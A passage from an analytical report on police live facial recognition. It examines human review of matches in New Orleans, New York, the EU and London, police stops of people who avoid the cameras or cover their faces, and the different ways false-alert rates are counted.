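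Even then, the policy says the match doesn't by itself justify a stop, let alone an arrest. As written, the policy has at least three people check the face before a detective can act on the result, which is more than the EU will require.

### How New Orleans bypassed its reviewers

New Orleans had a strict review rule too, but officers began receiving matches that no reviewer had checked. The city council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 to investigate certain violent crimes. Officers had to send a picture of the suspect to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners searched for a match. The centre reported a match only if at least two examiners agreed. Police also had to report their searches to the council.

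Meanwhile, a private non-profit called Project NOLA was running its own camera network in the city. More than 200 of the cameras used facial recognition to look for wanted people in real time. Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer reported in the Washington Post in May 2025 that, from early 2023, an app had sent alerts directly to officers' phones with the name and location of the possible match.

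An officer could therefore learn within moments where a suspect was, without sending anything to Baton Rouge. The Post found that the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, but police didn't include them in their reports to the council. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 until the department could be sure they complied with the law.

The council had wanted two trained examiners to check matches, but this safeguard depended on a detective with a picture asking the centre for a name. With Project NOLA, the cameras had already done the search, so the examiners had no request to review. Officers may well have compared the pictures on their phones before they stopped anyone. That might have satisfied a rule against solely automated decisions, but it wasn't the check the council had wanted.

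The city's procedure would also have been hard to apply to live alerts, because the person would probably have walked away while two examiners in another city compared the faces. If a rule requires human review of live alerts, some wanted people will escape unless reviewers can respond within seconds.

The EU's two-person rule would close this loophole because it applies to any action based on an identification, however the search began. An officer who received an alert on a phone would need a second person to confirm it before making a stop. But this works only if officers record in their reports that an alert prompted the stop. Otherwise, neither a court nor a city council can tell that a check was required.

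### New York's missing reviews

In New York, staff didn't always follow the procedure. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation published a report on the NYPD's use of facial recognition. It found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The report also found that the NYPD largely complied with a city law requiring it to publish its surveillance policies. A force can therefore meet a duty to publish its rules on human review without always carrying out the reviews.

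About a third of searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division went ahead without the required supervisor review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the report. It is unclear how many searches this represents, because *Biometrics* attributes the NYPD's roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, while CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division.

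The published coverage shows that a supervisor review can be missing from a large share of cases even when policy requires it. An investigator may still have compared the faces in those cases, and colleagues may have agreed. The coverage doesn't show how many of these searches produced a wrong match, so it can't establish whether skipping the review led to more mistakes.

CaraComp reported that investigators also searched with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins, against department policy. The NYPD did this in 2017, when detectives with a poor picture of a suspected beer thief searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the suspect looked like him. A reviewer can't correct this mistake by comparing the search photograph with the candidates, because the search photograph doesn't show the suspect.

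Another weakness is that investigators may search photographs outside the permitted collection. The NYPD's policy normally limits searches to its own arrest and parole photographs. In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, alleged that an Intelligence Division unit had searched other photographs when the main unit found no match. If so, police treated a failed official search as a reason to try a less controlled one.

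At the time, the policy allowed an outside search if any one of three senior officials approved it for a specific case. The February 2026 version calls for approval from all three. The extra approvals may discourage unnecessary searches, but they don't make the comparison of faces more accurate.

The Legal Aid Society's letter also described the case of Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after a facial recognition search in a public lewdness investigation. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told CBS New York that the suspect was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Reviewers who saw only two faces might have missed the difference in height. The detective's enquiries should have revealed it, so a review of the faces can't replace the search for other evidence.

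The Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations, and the NYPD said it was reviewing the report. The Daily Dot reported that the NYPD had rejected 14 of 15 earlier recommendations on surveillance from the same watchdog, including two on how the police used and audited facial recognition.

### Training, accuracy and reasons

The table compares what the main rules ask of the person who checks a match.

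| Rule | Who has to check | What the reviewer needs | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Someone with "meaningful" involvement in a significant decision | Not defined in the Act | Since February 2026 |
| Met policy | An engagement officer | Special training | Since September 2024 |
| EU rule on live identification | Any person | Not specified in the rule | Since February 2025 |
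| EU two-person rule | Two people, separately | Competence, training and authority | From December 2027, unless the law exempts police |
| Washington State law | At least one person | Training and authority to change the decision | Since July 2021 |
| NYPD policy | An investigator, colleagues and a supervisor | Special training for investigators | Current version since February 2026 |

Washington State has the clearest definition of a meaningful review. But it only covers who does the review, not how they do it, so a trained officer with the power to reject a match could approve it after one second and still meet the definition. Requiring training also doesn't ensure that the officer is good at matching faces, because short courses improve this skill little.

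None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for reviewers. Legislators could set one, as they already do for software. Virginia requires police facial recognition to use an algorithm that has achieved at least 98% true positives in a federal test, but it doesn't require the officers who check the results to reach a comparable score. The EU's reference to "competence" might eventually lead to testing, but the Act doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

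Record-keeping rules are also weak. Under the AI Act, systems covered by the two-person rule will have to log who verified each match, but not why the reviewers thought the faces matched. The logs would at least reveal a missing review like those in New York. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act slightly loosened logging rules by removing a requirement for police to record their justification each time they look up or share a personal record.

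The operators' logs from Home Office deployments come closer to recording the judgement itself. A supervisor or a court could check even a short reason, such as "same scar on left cheek", against the pictures. But the reason wouldn't reliably show whether the reviewer had deferred to the alert, because a reviewer influenced by the alert may sincerely believe the scar convinced them.

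## May police stop people who avoid the cameras or cover their faces?

Rules on checking a match apply only once the software has produced one. Someone who turns back before reaching the cameras, or walks past them with their face covered, may never trigger an alert. An officer who stops that person can base the decision only on their behaviour.

In most public places in England and Wales, it is not an offence to turn back from the cameras or cover your face. An officer can ask why you did it, but you can decline to answer and walk on. Officers can order people to uncover their faces where an inspector has authorised it, and since June 2026 it can be a crime to hide your face near some protests. Using the cameras doesn't give the police any extra powers, yet at one London trial in 2019, officers arrested twice as many people for whom the encounter began with avoiding the cameras as people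 flagged by a facial recognition alert.

### How the London briefings changed

At a briefing in Stratford in July 2018, officers heard that turning round and refusing to walk past the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion" in itself, because people have a right to privacy. But the briefing also presented "turnarounds" as evidence that LFR was disrupting crime. Fussey and Murray call this a mixed message. Turning someone away disrupts crime only if that person was going to commit one, so the claim about disruption implied that turning round was suspicious.

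In Soho that December, briefings told officers to consider stopping people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras "intentionally". Officers had to judge for themselves what counted as intentional and how suspicious it was. Requiring intent was a weak limit, because anyone who reads a sign and chooses another route is avoiding the cameras intentionally.

The Romford briefings in early 2019 dropped the word "intentional" and put more emphasis on discretion. Officers could consider an identity check on anyone whose avoidance they found suspicious. They could also use their handheld devices to check someone the cameras had missed.

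Officers had a practical reason to care about avoidance, because signs that let innocent people avoid the cameras also let wanted people do so. Several officers on the street teams complained that leaflets and online publicity made wanted people harder to find, and some blamed the publicity for there being only one alert at the second Stratford deployment.

### Romford, 31 January 2019

The police arrested eight people at the first Romford deployment, but only two after alerts from the van. Another two were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught in a nearby shopping centre. An officer from the deployment checked them against the watchlist with a handheld device, and neither was on it.

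The other four people arrested had tried to avoid facial recognition. One pulled down their hood to hide their face as they passed the cameras. An officer found this suspicious, approached them and used a handheld device to check their face against the watchlist. The device matched them to someone wanted for a serious offence. Two people walked past the information boards and immediately ran down a side street, where officers caught and searched them. Officers also searched someone who had avoided the van. All three searches led to arrests for drug offences.

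Only the person in the hood was on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray object that police arrested some of the avoiders for less serious crimes than those they had cited to justify the deployment, and they call this "surveillance creep". The arrests also occupied so many officers that the Met ended the deployment early, at about 4.30 pm.

An officer needs reasonable grounds before starting a search, so finding drugs doesn't show that the search was lawful. The published account doesn't include the officers' grounds. Running away at the sight of a police sign is more suspicious than crossing the road, so the officers may have had a better case for searching the two people who ran than the person who only avoided the van.

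In the most disputed encounter that day, police fined a man £90 for a public order offence. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the researchers that officers fined him for having a scarf over his mouth and chin. She said they goaded him and he apparently swore, although she didn't hear it. The Met's commanding officers, who reviewed body-worn camera footage, said that the man became aggressive and abusive when officers confronted him, and that a fine was the standard response.

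One of the researchers watched separate footage filmed by a media crew. It shows the confrontation escalating, which is consistent with either account. The *Independent*'s story about the incident mostly repeated what the campaigners had posted on Twitter, so it isn't separate evidence. Fussey and Murray did not judge whether the fine was justified.

The two sides disagree about who provoked whom, but the argument began only because officers stopped a man who had covered his face. The footage also shows an officer photographing him with a handheld device early in the encounter. The officer mentioned the photograph while taking it, but the man gave no sign of agreeing. The search found no match.

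### Disputed stops in Soho and at London Bridge

The police told the researchers that officers had not stopped anyone for avoiding the cameras in Soho. Carlo disputes this too, and describes a young man who had pulled a scarf over his face because of the cold. Carlo says officers checked his identity and made him late for work. Fussey and Murray suggest that the police may not have gathered all their information by the time of the debriefing.

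They also find it striking that officers recorded no such stops in crowded Leicester Square but made four arrests in much quieter Romford, and think officers used their discretion inconsistently. That is likely, but the instructions had also changed, and someone avoiding a camera is harder to notice in a Christmas crowd.

Carlo described a more recent case in a witness statement for the *Thompson* litigation. At a deployment near London Bridge in February 2024, Carlo saw an officer try to stop a passer-by whose face was covered, and asked why. The officer reportedly accepted that people could legally cover their faces, but said doing so was "suspicious activity" that entitled him to try to stop and question the person. Carlo also reported seeing similar stops at several other deployments.

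Holgate and Farbey ruled the statement inadmissible because it was about how officers behaved in practice, while the claim challenged only the wording of the Met's policy. The judges did not decide whether the incident had happened as Carlo described it, so the statement remains the untested account of a campaigner who was a party to the case.

If the account is right, the officer was free to ask a question, but a covered face alone would not have allowed him to hold someone who wanted to leave.

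### When covering your face is against the law

No general law in England and Wales requires people to show their faces in public. Big Brother Watch's *A guide to facial recognition at protests* advises that people may cover their faces and avoid the cameras, and that police may ask why but can't make anyone walk through the camera area.

The main exception used to be section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. An inspector who expects crime in an area can authorise officers there, for up to 24 hours, to order people to remove face coverings. A more senior officer can extend the authorisation. The officer giving the order must be in uniform and reasonably believe the person is wearing the item wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Refusing is an offence. Someone who covers their face only to keep it private from a camera is still concealing their identity, so they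 would have to obey even though their motive is innocent. But the section doesn't let officers search people for masks, and it doesn't take effect just because the police have parked a facial recognition van nearby.

Under section 60AA, a person commits an offence only by disobeying an order. The government thought this left a loophole, because a protester could take off a mask when told to and put it back on elsewhere. Parliament therefore made it an offence to wear or use something that conceals a person's identity in an area the police have designated because of a protest. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the maximum penalty as a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both.

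An officer of at least inspector rank can designate an area if they reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, that it has involved or is likely to involve crime, and that the designation would help to prevent or control that crime. Liberty gives the time limit as 24 hours and the factsheet gives it as 48, probably because the police can extend the first period. Byline Times (2026) reported that the offence came into force on 29 June 2026.

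People who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons are exempt, but the factsheet doesn't list avoiding facial recognition as an exemption. So if the police use LFR in a designated area, a protester who objects to it may have to show their face or stay away. While the law was still a bill, Whetton (2025) argued in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* that it could conflict with the rights to free expression and assembly.

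Some people already stay away from places where police use the cameras. Carlo decided not to attend an anti-monarchy demonstration at the King's Coronation in 2023 after the Met announced that it would use LFR there. Under the Met's policy, officers who authorise deployments are to consider whether the cameras would deter people from a lawful protest.

### What police guidance says about turning back

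National guidance treats avoidance as a right. The College of Policing's *Where* (2022) tells forces to put up signs early enough for people to "exercise their right not to walk into the zone of recognition". British Transport Police goes further in its answers to common questions about its 2026 pilot, calling participation "voluntary" and promising clear markings and other routes for people who don't want to walk through.

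But neither these answers nor the provisions of the Met's current policy that Holgate and Farbey quote cover how officers should treat someone who takes another route. The provisions require signs outside the zone of recognition and officers who can answer questions. A constable who sees someone turn back may therefore have to rely on personal judgement, as officers did in Romford. A force could prevent this by instructing officers that turning back isn't a reason for a stop.

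### Is avoiding a camera suspicious?

Fussey and Murray describe five people in Romford whom officers stopped for avoiding the cameras or covering their faces. Officers arrested four of them and fined the other. These cases alone can't show whether avoidance predicts offending, because you would also need to know how many innocent people avoided the cameras, including those whom officers stopped and let go. The police's figures don't include the stop of the young man in Soho, for example, which may have happened.

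Suppose 10,000 people approach a deployment, and police who knew everything about them would have grounds to arrest 100. Twenty of those 100 avoid the cameras. If officers stopped everyone who avoided the cameras and identified all 20 offenders, they would make 20 arrests. The table shows how much those arrests would reveal about avoidance, depending on how many of the other 9,900 people also avoid the cameras.

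| Share of innocent people who avoid the cameras | Innocent people stopped | Arrests | Chance that someone who avoids the cameras is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 2% | 198 | 20 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 20 | 1% |

The police could report the same 20 arrests in every row. In the bottom row, 1% of the people who avoid the cameras are offenders, the same share as in the whole crowd, so officers would do just as well by stopping people at random.

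People have many innocent reasons to avoid a camera or cover their faces, though nobody seems to have measured how often those reasons apply. The Star's *UK police use of facial recognition tests public's tolerance* (2020) reported that football fans in Cardiff covered their faces to protest against the cameras. Other people do it for their health or religion, or to keep warm. The Romford arrests took place on what Fussey and Murray call the coldest day of the winter, when a hood or scarf was very weak evidence that someone was avoiding the cameras.

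The police can reasonably answer that officers don't judge one action in isolation. In Soho, officers told the researchers that they relied on experience to decide which behaviour was suspicious. Under the official rules on stop and search, behaviour can also provide grounds, for example when someone on the street at night is obviously trying to hide something. The person in the hood is the best evidence for this view, because an officer noticed their reaction and found that they were wanted for a serious offence, although the cameras had not picked them out.

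An officer can reasonably take avoidance into account alongside other grounds for suspicion, such as a description of a suspect or a bulge that looks like a knife. Avoidance alone is probably not enough. Even if someone is avoiding the police, an officer still doesn't know which crime to suspect them of or what a search might find. If the police want to rely on avoidance, they should record every stop that follows it, including those where they find nothing.

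### Can people really say no?

The police rely on common-law powers to scan faces, so they don't need each passer-by's permission. But the government's code of practice for surveillance cameras describes overt surveillance as "surveillance by consent", and requires the community's consent to be informed rather than assumed. Fussey and Murray argue that consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative and can choose it without being penalised.

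The London trials often failed to give people enough information in time. On the first morning in Soho, people passed through the cameras' view before they reached the signs, and the van was unmarked. At the other deployments, people saw the signs only a few seconds before entering the cameras' view. The researchers regularly saw officers handing out leaflets and patiently explaining the trial, although some campaigners said very few leaflets reached the public. The leaflets used in Stratford and Romford contained less information about the purpose of the cameras and who the police were looking for than those used at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival.

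How easily people could avoid the cameras also varied. In Romford, they could cross the street, but in Stratford they had to walk for another 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station. Permanent cameras, like those the Met plans for the West End, could be even harder to avoid, because someone who works nearby might need to take a detour every day.

A penalty can take away people's choice to avoid the scan, even when the signs are clear and another route is easy. If the man in the scarf had walked past the van uncovered and the software had found no match, it would have deleted his template immediately and no officer would have spoken to him. Because he covered his face, an officer photographed him at close range and searched the watchlist anyway. He lost the privacy he was trying to protect, and the encounter cost him £90. Anyone who saw this would have had a good reason to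 walk past the cameras, whether or not they agreed to the scan.

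## How do human decisions shape the published false-alert rate?

The police can be sure that an alert was wrong only if someone identifies the person. When an officer rejects an alert or loses the person in a crowd, nobody does, so the force has to choose how to count the alert. It must also choose whether to divide false alerts by the number of alerts or by the number of faces scanned. Critics put the error rate in the London trials at 81%, while the Met now reports 0.0003%. The software has improved since the trials, but much of that gap comes from different ways of counting errors.

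### Six rates from 42 alerts

Of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed, officers rejected 16 and lost four people they had wanted to stop. They checked the other 22 people, and the match was wrong for 14 and right for eight. These counts produce at least six different percentages.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that a check confirmed as correct | 8 of 42 | 19% |
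| Alerts that a check confirmed as wrong | 14 of 42 | 33% |
| Alerts that officers rejected | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Checked people who were the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that officers rejected or a check confirmed as wrong | 30 of 42 | 71% |
| Alerts that no check confirmed as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |

The 64% is the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how often officers checked the wrong person. But it reflects the officers' judgement as well as the software's performance, because officers had already rejected the matches they didn't believe.

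To work out how often the software was wrong, you would need to know who the other 20 people were. The share of wrong alerts was 33% if all of them were on the watchlist and 81% if none were. Three of the rejected alerts paired people of different sexes or ethnicities, so a more realistic minimum is 40%.

Even the number of alerts depends on which ones researchers count. Fussey and Murray left out three early alerts that no officers were in place to answer, and one repeat alert in Romford. The later joint article by Fussey and colleagues leaves out the same three but includes the repeat, so its table totals 43 alerts. Officers accepted 27 of the 43, and nine of the 43 were correct. Including the repeat raises the share of correct alerts from 19% to 21% overall, and from 38% to 44% for that day in Romford.

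### Where the 81% came from

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, an article in the trade magazine Police Professional, is typical of how the press reported the London results. In its headline, all 34 alerts without a confirmed match count as mistakes. Fussey and Murray had warned against this in a footnote, where they wrote that the software was "verifiably" correct eight times, which didn't mean it was correct only eight times.

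Campaigners had already used a similar method. In 2018, Big Brother Watch claimed that 98% of British police matches were false. According to Fussey and Murray, it seems to have reached that figure by comparing the number of alerts with the number of people whose identity officers confirmed. It later put the Met's figure at 84.7%, counting 150 of 175 matches since 2016 as false, though those numbers give 85.7%. The ten trials alone had produced 150 alerts, 96 of them at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, so Big Brother Watch's figure for the Met mostly described old software.

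Evaluators often prefer to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. This produces a far lower rate, because the cameras can scan thousands of faces an hour and most trigger no alert. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 faces over the six London deployments, the rate per face would have been only 0.07%, even with all 34 unconfirmed alerts counted as false.

The rate per face is a legitimate estimate of how likely an ordinary passer-by is to trigger a false alert. Before stopping someone, an officer needs a different figure, which is how likely an alert is to be wrong.

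A recent trial at London railway stations shows how much the false-alert rate can depend on whether it is calculated from faces scanned or from alerts. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is 0.0003% of faces, the same as the Met's rate, but 100% of alerts. False alerts made up a small share of the Met's alerts because its cameras also correctly flagged hundreds of people on its watchlist.

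Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false-alert rate per face had therefore fallen to 0.0002%, because the force had scanned more faces without another false match.

Anyone publishing a rate per face also needs to state the size of the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Met's software, the rate was 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist but 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people, according to Holgate and Farbey. A force with a short watchlist can report a much lower rate than the Met while using the same software.

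Neither rate covers the people the software misses. A system that never produced an alert would have no false ones, but it would also miss everyone on the watchlist. The College of Policing therefore lists the "true recognition rate" as one of two main measures of accuracy. It measures how reliably the system picks out people on the watchlist. Forces can't work out this rate from an ordinary deployment, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To get round this during the London trials, the Met loaded pictures of its own officers and staff onto a separate "blue" list, which it used to monitor how well the system performed.

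### When an officer's opinion is the only evidence

South Wales Police's trials relied even more on opinion, because the Cardiff researchers counted an alert as a "true positive" if the operator accepted it. The joint article lists the results for each event, and a selection shows how much they varied.

| Event | Alerts | Accepted by operators | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, 2017 | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
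| Elvis Festival, Porthcawl | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Boxing match | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Autumn rugby internationals | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Liam Gallagher concert | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Six Nations rugby, 2018 | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| Stereophonics concert | 5 | 0 | 0% |

By this definition, every alert at the Liam Gallagher concert was correct and every alert at the Stereophonics concert three months later was false. These results depend on how a few operators judged only 11 pairs of pictures, and confirming a person's identity could have changed any of those judgments.

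At the Six Nations matches, operators accepted 22 of 48 alerts, for a success rate of 46%. If identity checks had confirmed only half of those 22 matches, the rate would have been 23%.

A rate that combines several events can also mislead. Across all the South Wales deployments in the article, operators accepted 158 of 2,900 alerts, or about 5%. Without the Champions League final, they accepted 80 of 268, or 30%. The final, where the pictures were poor and the software was an early version, produced nine-tenths of the alerts, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any other deployment.

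An officer can accept a wrong match or reject a correct one. The Soho officer left the van and made a correct stop, although a colleague thought the match was wrong. If the officer had waited for the colleague, the Met would have recorded one more rejected alert and one fewer correct one, even though the software had produced the same alert.

Careful checking can therefore make software look worse than it is. If 990 out of 1,000 alerts were correct, officers as accurate as the Sydney passport staff would still reject about 68 of the 1,000, mostly by mistake. A force that counted every rejection as a false alert would report a false-alert rate of nearly 7% when the true rate was 1%.

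If officers accepted every alert and managed to find and check everyone, they would produce the correct figure of 1%, but they would also stop all ten of the wrong people. A force that wants a low published rate therefore has a reason to prefer officers who rarely reject alerts, even though the purpose of the human check is to reject wrong matches. Nobody has shown that this incentive influences officers, but it is a good reason not to judge a force on this rate alone.

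### The Met's current figures

The Met's recent rates are low by any definition, but they cover different periods and use different denominators.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.003% | 2.1% |
| Met, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | Not given | 453 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
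| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | Not given | 10 | 0.0003% | Not given |
| Met, 1 January to 10 October 2025 | Not given | Not given | 12 | Not given | Not given |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The first, second and fourth rows come from the judgment in Thompson's case, and the third comes from the Metropolitan Police announcement of its 2025 annual report. The judges described the 2024 rate as one false alert for every 33,435 faces.

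South West Londoner used the Met's deployment records to calculate that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false, so it is an unreliable baseline. The 2025 figure implies that the Met now receives roughly 2,000 alerts a year. If officers left only four people alone because they thought the match was wrong, they rejected about 0.2% of alerts, compared with 38% in the trials.

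Between early 2024 and the year to September 2025, the Met's false alerts per face scanned fell to about a ninth of their earlier level, but the share of alerts that were false fell only to about a quarter of its earlier level. The share fell less because the system was also producing fewer alerts of any kind per face. The Met raised its threshold in July 2024, which would be expected to reduce both correct and false alerts.

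The run of 453 alerts without a false one is good evidence of a real change. If 2.1% of alerts had still been wrong, the chance of such a run would have been less than one in 10,000. But it doesn't show that the rate fell to zero. A system that was wrong in 0.56% of its alerts would have a run like this about one time in 12, so the false alerts in 2025 don't necessarily mean that it got worse again.

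Accuracy claims from smaller forces need the same caution. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. With so few alerts, the true error rate could be as high as 5%.

The period covered by the Met's count of 12 is also unclear. The judges gave this count for the period up to 10 October 2025. In April 2026, Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gave the same number for "last year". Both can be right only if the Met had no false alerts in the last 12 weeks of 2025. The Met may instead have repeated the number it had given the court. Its next annual report should clarify the period, but in November 2026 its website still listed the 2025 report as the latest.

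Performance also looks better in the street than in the laboratory's test. The street rate of 1 false alert in 33,435 faces is less than a fifth of the test's 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, although the Met used the same threshold of 0.6 for most of that period. The test figure was a worst case, and conditions may have been easier in the street. But the testers knew who their volunteers were. Officers don't know who everyone is, so some wrong alerts may be hidden among those they accepted and never confirmed.

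### How forces count people they never identify

The Metropolitan Police's log of individual deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. For the Hammersmith deployment on 8 January 2026, it lists eight alerts, seven "true alerts confirmed" and one "true alert unconfirmed", and gives a false-alert rate of 0%. If the unconfirmed alert was wrong, the rate was 12.5%.

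Greater Manchester Police uses the same columns. Its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 11 alerts in the city centre on 29 December 2025. Ten were confirmed as true and one was true but unconfirmed, and the false-alert rate was again zero. The register lists three arrests and seven people dealt with in some other way, but no outcome for the unconfirmed alert, whereas the Met's outcomes for Hammersmith cover all eight alerts.

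Big Brother Watch says it has seen people in London trigger an alert and walk on without officers stopping them, and that the Met sometimes recorded these matches as true. The two logs show that forces count some unconfirmed alerts as true, but they don't show why officers never confirmed them. The officers may have lost the person or been busy with someone else.

This is the opposite of the method behind the 81%, which counted every unconfirmed alert as false. Both methods replace a missing result with an assumption. The police's assumption is more reasonable today, since nearly all the alerts that officers check are right, but it would have been a bad one in 2018, when most checked alerts were wrong. If the Met had used its current columns for the trials and counted the four people officers lost as "true alerts unconfirmed", the false-alert rate would have been 71%.

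In these recent logs, the choice of how to count unconfirmed alerts makes only a small difference. Greater Manchester's register lists 42 alerts over six deployments between 19 December and 15 January, and officers confirmed 41 of them as true. Even if the remaining alert was wrong, only 2% of the alerts would be false. But a force with a false-alert rate of 0.5% can't ignore unconfirmed alerts, because a handful of them could double the rate.

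### Right person, nothing to arrest them for

Once in Romford and once in Soho, the software matched the right person to an out-of-date watchlist entry. Fussey and Murray counted both alerts as correct because the faces matched. If a correct alert must also be based on a current watchlist entry, only six of the 42 alerts qualify, or 14%.

An arrest doesn't prove that an alert was right, either, because officers in Soho also arrested someone whom the software had matched wrongly.

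Forces today also seem to classify alerts by whether the match was correct, regardless of the reason for the alert. At the first four deployments in the Met's 2026 log, the software produced 33 alerts. The Met recorded all 33 as true, 32 of them confirmed. Officers made 15 arrests, recorded four other outcomes and took no action on the remaining 14 alerts, more than two in five. Those 14 did not add to the false-alert rate because the Met had recorded them as true.

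Many of these people may have been on the watchlist for good reason. The Met includes people under court orders to check whether they are complying, and most of them may be complying. In July 2025, an alert in Lewisham led officers to a convicted stalker who wasn't wanted for anything. They found he was using a banned private-browsing app, and he went to prison. Big Brother Watch nevertheless objects, in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, that most of the people the system flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest.

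"No action" could also include people whose watchlist entries were out of date, as in Romford. Their stops were needless and resulted from a police mistake, but they appear in the same column of the log as the stop of a sex offender who was obeying every condition, where the system worked as intended. A separate column for outdated entries would show how often this mistake happens.

### Eight out of ten

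Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. In its annual report, the Met called this a very small sample and said any imbalance was "not statistically significant", according to the BBC.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, but ten cases leave a lot of room for chance. If the system kept producing false alerts in the same way, the long-run share involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on what share of the people walking past were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about one time in 18, which most statisticians wouldn't call significant. If a quarter were, this would happen about one time in 2,400.

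Nobody seems to know the ethnic make-up of the people scanned, because the software deletes the template of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert and doesn't record their ethnicity. The make-up of London as a whole is a poor substitute, because almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average, according to South West Londoner. The watchlist also matters because a group with more people on it could face a higher risk of false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

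Officers' decisions also affect this count. Officers never spoke to four of the ten people, so those four alerts were probably classed as false on an officer's judgement alone. If officers find it harder to judge faces of some ethnic groups, they may wrongly reject more correct matches for those groups, or accept more wrong ones that nobody then checks. Either mistake would distort the comparison between groups, and with only ten cases, reclassifying one or two is enough to change the result.

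The laboratory test has the same weakness. Its designers used a watchlist of 178,000 images, far longer than a real one, to generate enough alerts to study. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras around ten times each. At a threshold of 0.6, the software still produced only seven false matches, all involving people from ethnic minorities, according to *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the test and said the variation between groups at that setting was statistically insignificant.

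The test didn't find convincing evidence of a difference, but there may still have been one, since with seven errors it could have detected only a very large difference. A British professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* called this a "weak statistical basis" for general claims. The same criticism applies to using the seven cases, or the Met's ten, as proof of how biased the software is.

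### What would outsiders need to check the rate?

The deployment logs are much more useful than a single annual percentage. They include the watchlist size, the number of alerts and an estimate of the faces seen, and the Met's log also includes the threshold. An outsider can use them to calculate false alerts per face or per alert, and to work out how those rates would change if the unconfirmed alerts were wrong.

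But the logs add up the alerts for each day, so an outsider can't follow an individual alert from the match to the result. In the Hammersmith row, for example, readers can't tell which of the eight outcomes belongs to the unconfirmed alert. The columns also don't show whether officers confirmed a match with a fingerprint, a document or just a name.

A force could solve this by publishing one line of data for each alert. Each line would need to show the similarity score, the officer's decision before any contact, whether officers found the person, how they identified the person, and whether the watchlist entry was still current. It should also mark repeat alerts on the same person. To compare ethnic groups, outsiders would need the recorded ethnicity of everyone who triggered an alert, an ethnic breakdown of the watchlist, and an estimate of the ethnic mix of people who walked past. These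 figures would probably have to be added up over several years.

Publishing details of each alert does not require naming anyone. Fussey and Murray listed the time, score, decision and outcome of every alert in Soho and Romford, so readers can recalculate the London trial rates under a different definition and see that two of the eight correct matches were based on old information.

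## Which checking procedures reduce wrong stops?

In Romford, adding a second reviewer led to more wrong stops because either reviewer could start a stop. Requiring both to agree prevents many wrong stops when most alerts are wrong, but few when nearly all alerts are right, as they are now. In that case, it also lets more people on the watchlist walk away.

Other remedies include pooling reviewers' judgements, hiding information that could sway them, giving them more time and raising the alert threshold. Most of the evidence comes from online volunteers, and the only evidence from police officers is a few incidents in the London trials.

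### One reviewer or two

Suppose the software produces T correct alerts and F wrong ones. A reviewer accepts a share h of the correct alerts and a share f of the wrong ones, and officers stop the person every time the reviewer accepts an alert. The officers will make f × F wrong stops and miss (1 − h) × T people on the watchlist.

If two reviewers judge independently and both have to accept an alert, officers make f² × F wrong stops. Here f is the share of wrong alerts that a reviewer accepts, h is the share of right alerts that a reviewer accepts, and F and T are the numbers of wrong and right alerts. But either reviewer can reject a right alert, so officers miss (1 − h²) × T people. If one acceptance is enough, officers miss only (1 − h)² × T people but make (1 − (1 − f)²) × F wrong stops.

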